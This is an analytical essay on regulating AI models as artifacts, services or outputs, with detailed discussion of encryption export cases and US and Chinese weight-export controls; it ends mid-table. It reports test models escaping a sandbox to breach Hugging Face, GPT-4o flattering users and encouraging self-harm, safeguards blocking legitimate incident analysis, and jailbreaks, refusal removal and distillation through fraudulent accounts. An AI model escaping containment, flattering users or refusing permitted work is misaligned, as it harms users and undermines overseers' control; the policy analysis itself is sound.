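# Regulating AI Models as Artifacts or as Services: What Each Approach Misses

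## What a rule can control: weights, access and outputs

Laws and government orders on AI models limit how companies release the programs behind chatbots, image generators and automated assistants, and how people use them. A legislature can write rules for the model itself, as a file that someone publishes, exports or steals; for the company that lets people use a model over the internet; or for what the model produces (text, pictures, code, and actions taken on other computers). The choice matters because controlling one of these does not necessarily control the others. A company can cut off access to a model while copies of it keep running elsewhere, and an image can be illegal whichever model made it.

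### Weights and the request to a hosted model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. The weights start out random. During training, a developer runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a paper on the licence terms of AI models, describes the result as large arrays of numbers, often billions of them, which do nothing until separate "inference software" carries out the operations they encode. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software easily, so the weights are the scarce part. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International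 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), while copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

A product such as ChatGPT contains more than weights, and lawmakers have been slow to define where the model ends and the product begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in academic papers and official documents, and 43 of "AI model". Many of them don't clearly separate the two. The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the weights) and its architecture (the plan of how the parts connect), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under this definition, a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests is part of the system rather than the model, and someone who downloads the weights can run the model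 without it.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an app, and other programs send them through an API, an interface that lets software exchange requests and answers with the model. The model computes an answer in a data centre, a step called inference, and the provider sends back the answer while the weights stay on its computers. Because all the traffic passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can check requests before they reach the model and answers before they are sent back.

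Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that looked for requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or aimed at copying the model's abilities. When a classifier detected one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of those requests were harmless. Under its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company also keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests.

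Anthropic offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar split for the November versions. An inspector with only the weights could not tell which of the two services a customer was getting.

### What changes when people download the weights

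An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Because users run it on their own or rented machines, the developer loses most of the control that a hosting company has.

A developer that releases a model's weights first loses the ability to see how the model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that after a download, there is no central point from which the developer could observe how people use the model, adapt it or pass it on. Developers can embed watermarks in a model's outputs, or fingerprints that trace a modified copy to its source, but both are harder to maintain once the weights are public. They can also monitor abuse of comparable hosted models and infer what is probably happening with the downloaded ones, which may reveal a type of misuse but will rarely identify a user.

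The starkest difference is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not one whose weights it has released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update to the hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find a saved or reposted copy.

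A company that hosts its model can patch the model or its filters once for all users. After a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) led to the US order against access to Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

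Users can also alter a model they have downloaded. They can switch off any filter that came with it. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take more work to remove, but further training removes them. Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight text models retrained specifically to remove refusals, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Hosted models can also be altered, since some providers sell retraining through the API, and researchers have shown that this can weaken safeguards too. However, the altered copy stays on the provider's machines.

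The lack of central control also makes open weights useful. Researchers can study the model directly, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and speakers of minority languages can adapt a model they could not have afforded to train. A model can also be both open and hosted, because a company that publishes its weights can still sell hosted access to the model, and so can its competitors.

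### Three kinds of regulation

Artifact regulation applies to the model as an object, covering its weights and their publication, export, security or modification. For example, a law might require a company to get a licence before sending a file of weights abroad.

Service regulation applies when a provider gives people access to a model it runs. Italy's data protection authority used this kind of regulation in 2023 to ban ChatGPT from operating in the country.

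Output rules govern the text, code, images or actions that a model produces. A Chinese court applied such a rule when it convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material.

Both real examples come from Sun and colleagues, and neither fits the definitions neatly. The Italian complaint concerned personal data that OpenAI had collected and used to train the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures, but this did not change the weights, in which the data may well have remained embedded. In the AlienChat case, the judges still had to decide who was responsible for the output. They blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model's developers because they found that components of the application had elicited the obscene replies.

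### Retraining, copying and misuse at the time of use

Fine-tuning trains an existing model on additional data, usually with far less computation than the original training took. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans, but the same method can also be used to remove a model's refusals.

Distillation trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. The student's developer needs access to the teacher's outputs but not its weights. Distillation can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned its DeepSeek-V3 model on outputs from its R1 model for about $10,000, excluding the cost of earlier training. They also report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples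 from a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Since it needs a teacher, distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it can spread abilities that a company meant to keep behind an API.

Inference-time misuse is harmful use of a finished model through the requests, tools and computation a user gives it, without changing its weights. A user may try a jailbreak or split a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. A user may also connect the model to software that lets it browse the web, run programs and keep notes, which turns it into an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Many models can also solve harder problems when given more computation at this stage. A model's capabilities therefore depend partly on how it is used after training, which is a problem for the many laws that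 classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

### Six risk pathways

A risk pathway is a sequence of steps by which a model causes harm. Six pathways cover the cases from the 1990s to 2026.

1. Misuse through a hosted model. A user obtains harmful help from a model that its provider runs, whether by a jailbreak or by a request that looks legitimate.
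2. Misuse of downloaded weights, altered or not. A user runs an open-weight model for a harmful purpose on machines that the developer cannot see.
3. Theft of weights. Someone copies the file from the developer's computers and gets the model without the filters around it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but thought that current security might not hold against sophisticated attackers.
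4. Copying of ability by distillation. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
5. Harm by an AI agent that no user intended. In July 2026 OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
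6. Outputs that are harmful in themselves. A sexual image of a real person, made without consent, needs no further technical step to do damage.

One pathway can lead to another. If someone who steals or distills a model publishes the resulting weights, anyone can download and misuse them.

### One intrusion, three models

Suppose a person wants to break into a company's computer network but lacks the skill to do it alone. The criminal law on computer intrusion applies whatever tools they choose. Who else could stop them depends on which AI model they use.

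Suppose attackers start by asking a hosted model for help with malicious code. The provider can detect the request, refuse it or pass it to a weaker model, close the account and keep the record for investigators. A government could go further by regulating the service, ordering the provider to verify its customers or suspend access. An output rule might also apply if the law made the provider responsible for malicious code its model writes.

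Testing can partly show how well the provider's checks hold. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, and over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, roughly one that works across many different requests. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

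The checks also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July intrusion, they first sent the attacker's commands to hosted models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines to do the analysis, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house.

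The would-be intruder can do the same. The downloaded model will probably be somewhat weaker, though perhaps not by much. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and Kimi K3, released since then by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is among the models that keep the gap small. If the model refuses, the intruder looks for a version that somebody has already trained not to refuse. No provider sees the request. A hosting site could have removed the altered version, and a company renting out the computers might notice something, but the main decision was the developer's earlier one to publish the weights. Rules about that decision are artifact regulation. They might require the developer to test a copy deliberately retrained for misuse before release, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models, or to filter dangerous material out of the training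 data. Filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking because, as Casper and colleagues point out, offensive hacking and defensive security draw on closely intertwined abilities.

Finally, the intruder finds a third model. Another company made it by sending the original hosted model a huge number of questions through false accounts and training its own model on the answers, then published the weights. The intruder now has some of the ability that the first provider withheld, without that provider's classifiers. The first provider could have stopped this only while the copying was going on, months before the intruder appeared. It was well placed to try. Stout (2026) notes in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the owner of an API sees account creation, payment signals, proxy use and query patterns long before any regulator does. A duty to act on those signs would be service regulation.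 An artifact rule could apply to the new weights if the company that published them is within the government's reach. A ban on exporting or stealing the original weights would not help, because the company used only the model's answers and never obtained its weights.

Stout concludes that governments should police access through the API and leave open models alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) instead emphasises what developers do before release, which matters all the more because nobody can take back open weights. Each argument is strongest on the pathway it focuses on, which is large-scale copying through false accounts for Stout and misuse after a download for the taxonomy. Neither settles what a government should do about the other pathways, or about a rule that closes one pathway and pushes people towards another. For each case, from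 the encryption controls of the 1990s to the agent incidents of 2026, the question is which kind of rule reaches which pathway.

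## Export controls on encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies. From the 1970s, academics and companies developed strong methods, and by the 1990s a personal computer could run them. This worried US intelligence agencies, which relied on intercepting foreign communications. The State Department put encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons such as tanks, and anyone exporting it needed a licence. This was artifact regulation, since the requirement applied to the program itself, regardless of who would use it or why.

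### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for encryption algorithms. Source code is a program as programmers write it, in a language such as C. A program called a compiler has to translate it into object code, a string of 0s and 1s, before a computer can run it. Within three weeks the Department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the Department classified the diskette as a "defense article". He appealed twice within the Department, lost both times, and sued.

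Karn pointed out that the code on the disk did nothing until somebody compiled it, and that people abroad could already get it from the book or the internet. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his claims. Congress had barred the courts from reviewing what the government put on the Munitions List, so only the constitutional claims were left. Richey was willing to assume that the First Amendment covered the code. He rejected the free speech claim because the government was restricting the code to stop foreign targets from hiding their communications, which had nothing to do with any idea the code expressed.

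Richey therefore applied the O'Brien test, a fairly lenient one that the Supreme Court had devised in a case about burning draft cards. It allows the government to restrict expression if it acts within its constitutional powers, pursues an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Karn presented evidence that the algorithms were already available abroad, but Richey declined to examine whether further copies were dangerous because he considered that a foreign policy judgement for the President.

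A reader could type in or scan the code printed in the book, but Karn conceded that this took longer than using the disk, and Richey thought the extra effort was reason enough to treat the two differently under the law. In 1997, volunteers in Europe managed to scan the source code of PGP, a popular email encryption program, from books that its publisher had legally exported from the United States, and they put the working program online.

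### Code as speech in Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein was more successful in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that closely followed the code. The State Department at first said he needed a licence to export any of them. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the source code and the English instructions.

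A district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. At about the same time, President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which handles "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. His order said encryption should be treated differently from other software because the government was controlling it for what it could do, not for any information it conveyed. Commerce exempted most software from its export rules if it was publicly available or if foreigners could already get it elsewhere, but neither exemption applied to encryption software. Printed code stayed exempt, but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence, as did posting it on a website unless the publisher took steps to keep foreign users out. Releasing the code to a foreign national inside the United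 States also counted as an export.

Bernstein challenged the new rules too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) struck them down, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority called the licence requirement a prior restraint, meaning a rule that bars people from publishing without official permission. American courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to almost any other limit on speech. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests, a standard the majority considered little better than none. The agencies had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

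All this mattered only if source code was a form of expression. The majority held that it was, because programmers write it for one another to read as well as for machines to run. They left open whether object code was speech. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw encryption code mainly as a means of controlling a computer. Judge Myron Bright, who was in the majority, conceded that Nelson had a point about the code's function and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

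The ruling stood for less than five months. In September 1999 a short Ninth Circuit order, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they could, the government announced plans to change its rules. Bernstein was able to post Snuffle, and in 2003 the district court dismissed the rest of his lawsuit because the government was not threatening to enforce the revised rules against him. The withdrawn opinion, the best-known statement that code is speech, therefore has no legal force. It has still been influential, as Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Other courts have cited it, and many people in Silicon Valley remember the case as a victory for the slogan "code is speech".

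The decision that survived came from a case in Ohio brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print, but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code as "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

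However, Junger did not win the right to post his programs. The judges said that courts should still consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm. Because Commerce had just changed the rules, the judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the government had met that standard.

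Governments can still regulate code that counts as speech. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online.

### The published exclusion after 2000

A rule change in January 2000 interrupted both cases. The Commerce Department began to let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. Companies could sell consumer products with strong encryption to most countries after a single review. The government kept encryption on its control list and did not concede the argument about speech, but the people most likely to sue, academics and programmers who wanted to publish their code, now had little reason to do so.

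The current rules still follow this approach. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce does not control "published" software or technology, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Examples include a book in a public library and a file on a website anyone can visit. Encryption software remains a partial exception. Its source code falls outside the regulations once it is publicly available, but publishers of code that uses non-standard cryptography, roughly a method that no recognised standards body has adopted or published, must first notify the government. The compiled program is also exempt if its source code meets these conditions. Until 2021, every publisher of encryption source code had to notify the government.

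Commerce made another exception in 2020, for files that a 3D printer or an automated machine tool can use directly to make a gun. Such a file stays under export control even after someone posts it online. The government can therefore narrow the exclusion for published software when it thinks a file is dangerous enough, subject to whatever limits the courts set. So far the exclusion has mostly favoured open-weight models. The government's January 2025 export rule for model weights exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, compares this gap to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online.

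### How far weights resemble encryption code

Model weights are like encryption software in two ways. Anyone can copy them almost for free, so a single leak or upload can make them available worldwide. They are also functional, in that people want them and governments worry about them mainly because of what a computer does with them.

Encryption software hid messages, which was what governments feared and what every user wanted, and no one could build a version that worked for banks but not for smugglers. A developer can train an AI model to refuse help with a cyberattack while still helping with ordinary programming. Regulators can therefore demand safeguards without banning the product, which they could not do with encryption in the 1990s. Such safeguards work poorly for models with open weights because users can train the refusals away. The closest equivalent in the 1990s was the weakened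 export version, which American companies sold abroad with short keys that intelligence agencies could break. A free program called Fortify soon restored full-strength encryption to the export version of Netscape's web browser.

People also cannot read weights. A competent programmer could learn an encryption algorithm from Schneier's book and write the code themselves, so controlling the disk never kept the knowledge from spreading. Nobody can learn a model's weights from a paper that describes the model. Even the exemption for printed matter would be useless in practice, because at 500 numbers a page, a fairly small model with eight billion weights would fill 16 million pages. If a government stops an unpublished file of weights from leaving a developer's computers, outsiders therefore can't easily reconstruct it.

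The expense of making a model has a similar effect. One student wrote Snuffle, but only a well-funded company can develop a leading AI model, and the largest models are also expensive to run. Encryption software worked on any home computer. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware. Others are small enough for a personal device. A government can therefore try to control the chips or data centres that the largest models need, as well as the model file, but this does little to control a capable model that fits on a laptop.

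The last difference is that a company can sell the use of a model without handing over the weights. Encryption was hard to sell this way in the 1990s, because customers would have had to share their secret messages with the seller to have them encrypted. Export officials could therefore reasonably assume that people needed a copy of the software to encrypt messages. A foreign user can use a hosted model while its weights stay in an American data centre, so export controls on the weights do not prevent that user from misusing or distilling the model.

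### Are weights speech?

If the First Amendment protects weights as it protects source code, a US law requiring a licence to publish them would face the objections Bernstein raised. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for views on open models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights organisation, replied that the government might have to tailor its policies to satisfy the First Amendment. A joint letter led by CDT and Mozilla went further, warning that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights burden scientific dialogue.

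Rozenshtein thinks this misreads the encryption cases. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to one another, and weights don't serve that purpose. Even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He also borrows an objection to *Junger* from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued that handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make padlocks speech. If an object counted as speech merely because it conveys information about itself, the First Amendment would cover everything.

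One possible reply is that weights are scientific data, which can be valuable even when nobody can read it directly. Researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a published file is much more useful to them than a description. Rozenshtein answers that such data might deserve protection, but that people still use weights mainly to make a computer do something. I find this persuasive for ordinary downloads but less so for a university laboratory.

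A bolder view is that language models are themselves speech. Writing in Lawfare in July 2024, Paradis called them models of expressive activity and argued that they have a clear claim to the strongest constitutional protection, although he accepted that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the opposite position. A chatbot may say that Paul was the best Beatle when neither the user nor anyone at the company believes it, so it is hard to say which human is communicating. On this view, weights are closer to a tool for making speech, and such tools have some protection but less than speech itself.

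The better argument for protecting weights relies on people's right to receive information, so it applies even if weights express nothing. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) uses this right to argue that the First Amendment covers what AI models produce. If that is correct, a ban on weights could be unconstitutional because it cuts people off from the outputs. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this argument, saying that the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. But he adds that most people use hosted models, so they can get the outputs without the weights. That answer is weaker for someone who wants an output that every hosting company refuses to provide, or who cannot safely send private data to one.

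No court decision on encryption settles whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) also considers this unclear, but argues that the government should include First Amendment protections in any licensing regime for weights without waiting for an answer. The Ninth Circuit panel's objections in *Bernstein* suggest that a court would look for specific grounds for refusing a licence, a deadline that binds everyone involved, and a prompt appeal to a judge.

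These protections would not remove the main difficulty. Courts usually prefer the government to punish unlawful publication afterwards rather than prevent it. Punishment comes too late for a dangerous model, because no one can recall the copies. Preventing the harm therefore means acting before publication, which is when the First Amendment restricts the government most. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A licence required only for models that had failed specific tests, such as tests for help with biological weapons, would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one required for all large models, since the government could point to a real harm and show that the rule addressed it.

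### What the controls achieved

The controls did slow the spread of strong encryption. American companies dominated the software market, and for years many of their foreign customers got short keys by default because the companies could export those more easily. Few people outside the intelligence agencies can judge how valuable that was. The controls also discouraged publication at home. Junger told the court in Bernstein's case that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, faced a criminal investigation.

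Export controls did not keep strong encryption from people determined to get it. The State Department justified the policy by citing foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers, who had more reason than most to find a foreign program or type in code from a book. The weakened products also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

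Export controls on model weights need not fail as those on encryption software did. Encryption software escaped control partly because it was small, readable and easy to recreate, and an unpublished frontier model is none of those things. Timing matters for both, however. While a few companies hold the only copies of a model, a government can require them to secure the weights or test the model before release, and it knows whom to hold responsible. After publication, an export rule mainly restricts people who obey it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that such controls work only at the right chokepoints. Even a well-timed rule covers only the models within a government's reach. The United States has as little power over a foreign company that trains its own model and publishes the weights as it had over a foreign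 programmer who wrote his own encryption.

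## Export controls on model weights in the US and China

The United States created an export control for AI model weights in January 2025, stopped enforcing it that May and deleted it in November 2026. China proposed one in October 2026. Both controls required a licence to send a powerful model abroad as a file, but let foreigners use the same model over the internet without one. Both also treated 10^26 operations of training compute as a sign that a model was powerful enough to worry about.

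### The US entry for model weights

In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned the chips that companies use to train models, but it also added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS singled out weights because they are harder to reproduce than a model's architecture and easy to copy once stolen.

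BIS gave exporters a worked example of how to count operations, using a simple network with N parameters. Running one piece of training data through the network takes about 2N operations, and working out how to correct the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND. By this formula, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Exporters had to count all training, including fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting the data.

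Exporters also had to count computation from a second model if more than a tenth of the training operations went on unpublished data that this one other model had generated. They added the computation used to generate the data and, if the second model's weights were unpublished, the computation used to train it. Suppose a company trained a large private model with 2 × 10^26 operations and used its answers to train a small one with a hundredth as many. The small model would still have needed a licence, which a count of its own training operations would not have shown. In theory, the rule could also have caught a rival that copied a model through its API, but only if the rival applied for a US licence to export the copy.

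The licence requirement applied to every country, including allies. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies from the listed countries could keep the weights without a licence in most of the world if the data centre met detailed security standards. They could not keep them in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

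BIS also claimed authority over weights that companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. A French company that used such chips would have needed US permission to send the weights to an Indian customer. Giving a foreign employee in the United States access to weights could also count as an export, as it could with encryption code in the 1990s. BIS exempted permanent staff of companies based in the listed countries, so American laboratories did not need a licence for each foreign researcher.

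### What the entry left out

The entry did not apply to published weights. BIS used its usual definition of "published" and did not give weights the special treatment it gives encryption software. A developer could therefore have published the weights of even the most capable model without a licence, but would have needed one to sell the same weights privately to a company in Brazil.

BIS said that it generally exempted open-weight models and wanted to address only the most serious risks from frontier models. The exemption may have seemed to give up little control at the time, because the companies with the strongest American models had commercial reasons to keep the weights private.

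BIS also left private models built on published ones outside the entry, unless the developer had added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations of training or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The limit stopped a company from taking a published model, training it again on the same scale, and exporting the result as if it were still the public version.

Another exclusion tried to limit the control to models more advanced than those anyone could download. BIS would not control a model trained with fewer operations than were needed to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. If matching that model required 3 × 10^26 operations, private models trained with fewer would not be controlled. BIS added that the figure should not fall as training methods improved, because models that had escaped control could then come back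 under it. Exporters could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify their model.

This moving limit was flawed because BIS measured it in training operations rather than capability. Suppose a foreign company published an excellent model trained with only 10^25 operations. The limit based on that model would be 10^25, but models below 10^26 were already exempt. An American company that had inefficiently trained a less capable private model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence to export its weights, even though its customers could download the better foreign model for free.

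In the rule, BIS deliberately placed "no new restrictions" on access to models through apps and APIs. It meant to control where weights and chips were located while letting people around the world keep using advanced models. The conditions for approved foreign data centres did not prohibit API access either, and would do so only if the government imposed equivalent limits on computers in the United States.

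### Non-enforcement and deletion

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. So 4E091 never restricted anyone in practice, but it stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

That left exporters in an odd legal position, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, examined in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce argued that its press release only began a repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished and concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect. However, it considered the instruction not to enforce the rule to be final, and therefore a rule itself, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress because Congress can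 overturn new rules.

Commerce had tried to finish rescinding the framework earlier in 2026. BIS sent the White House a rule to rescind parts of it on 26 February but withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The deletion took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies. The BIS press release (2026) described the rule only as a measure on remote access and did not mention weights.

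Since November, the US control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. General export rules still restrict dealings with embargoed countries and some military users.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of the technologies in the proposal, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the final list had not taken effect by early December.

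A large model needs to meet only one of the draft's three tests: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a position in the global top ten.

Together, the three tests catch models that a compute threshold alone would miss. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, so training them takes much less compute. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters might activate only 50 billion for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would meet the size test if the draft counts every parameter. The ranking test can catch a smaller model that performs unusually well, but it is less predictable for exporters because a model's rank depends on its competitors and on who does the ranking.

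The tests also differ in how easily an official could check them. Anyone with the file can count its parameters, and anyone with access to the model can test how well it performs. Training compute cannot be measured in either way, so officials depend largely on the developer's records, as BIS would have done.

Some of China's proposed AI export controls depend on what a technology does rather than how large it is. In ifeng's transcript *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson gave reporters two examples from cybersecurity. Under the proposal, companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but they could export AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities if they had a licence. The ministry said it wanted to keep attackers from using such tools against critical infrastructure or government systems.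 The line between the two may be hard to draw for a general-purpose model, since one that is good at finding vulnerabilities can often help exploit them.

From the day of the announcement until the revised list takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license Chinese technology for use abroad, or let a foreign owner take control of the technology, and whenever else the ministry tells them to register. On the form, they mainly state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, its purpose and its value. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is covered.

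China's controls would treat open-source releases more cautiously than the American rule did. They would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. But a company about to publish a restricted model would first need a licence, a step the BIS rule did not include. The ministry promises to approve these licences almost as soon as companies apply, so in practice the requirement may differ little from the US exemption. But it would give the government notice of each major release while the weights were still private, and a procedure it could later make stricter.

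The ministry would give similarly quick approval to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, do joint research with foreign resources or help write international standards. It also promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for purposes such as sharing technology and building AI capacity. The controls can therefore favour some recipients, as the American list of partners did.

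According to the transcript on ifeng, the ministry's general test for an export is whether a restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Under this test, installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as exporting it, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud would get easier approval. Access to a hosted model through an API, app or website does not count as exporting the model.

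The ministry also exempted "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This exemption fits the general test badly, because a model on a phone in Jakarta is a file that has left China. Officials may have assumed that a model small enough for a phone is not worth controlling. That assumption is reasonable for now, but small models have been improving quickly.

### Chinese rules for services at home

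China's main domestic rules on generative AI apply to services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer services for generating text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model and uses it only internally, however large the model is.

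Companies covered by the measures must train their models on lawfully obtained data and are responsible for what their services generate. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model, for example by training it further, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, separate rules have regulated outputs by requiring labels on AI-generated content.

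Chinese authorities focus mainly on chatbots offered to the public at home, but the export draft focuses on whether the technology itself leaves the country. The 2023 measures apply when a Chinese company's chatbot serves a user in Shanghai, but not when it serves a user in Jakarta from a data centre in China. The draft would not treat the Jakarta service as an export either. The company still has to obey China's other laws, and Indonesia can regulate the service, but neither set of Chinese AI rules was designed to protect the user in Jakarta or anyone that user might harm.

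### One model in four forms

Suppose a developer trains a private model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no published model is as capable. The table compares an American developer under the US rules with a Chinese developer under the draft, assuming the model is restricted rather than prohibited.

| Form | US rule as written in January 2025 | US since 19 November 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
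| Sold as a file to a bank in Brazil | Licence needed, normally refused | No entry for weights | Licence needed |
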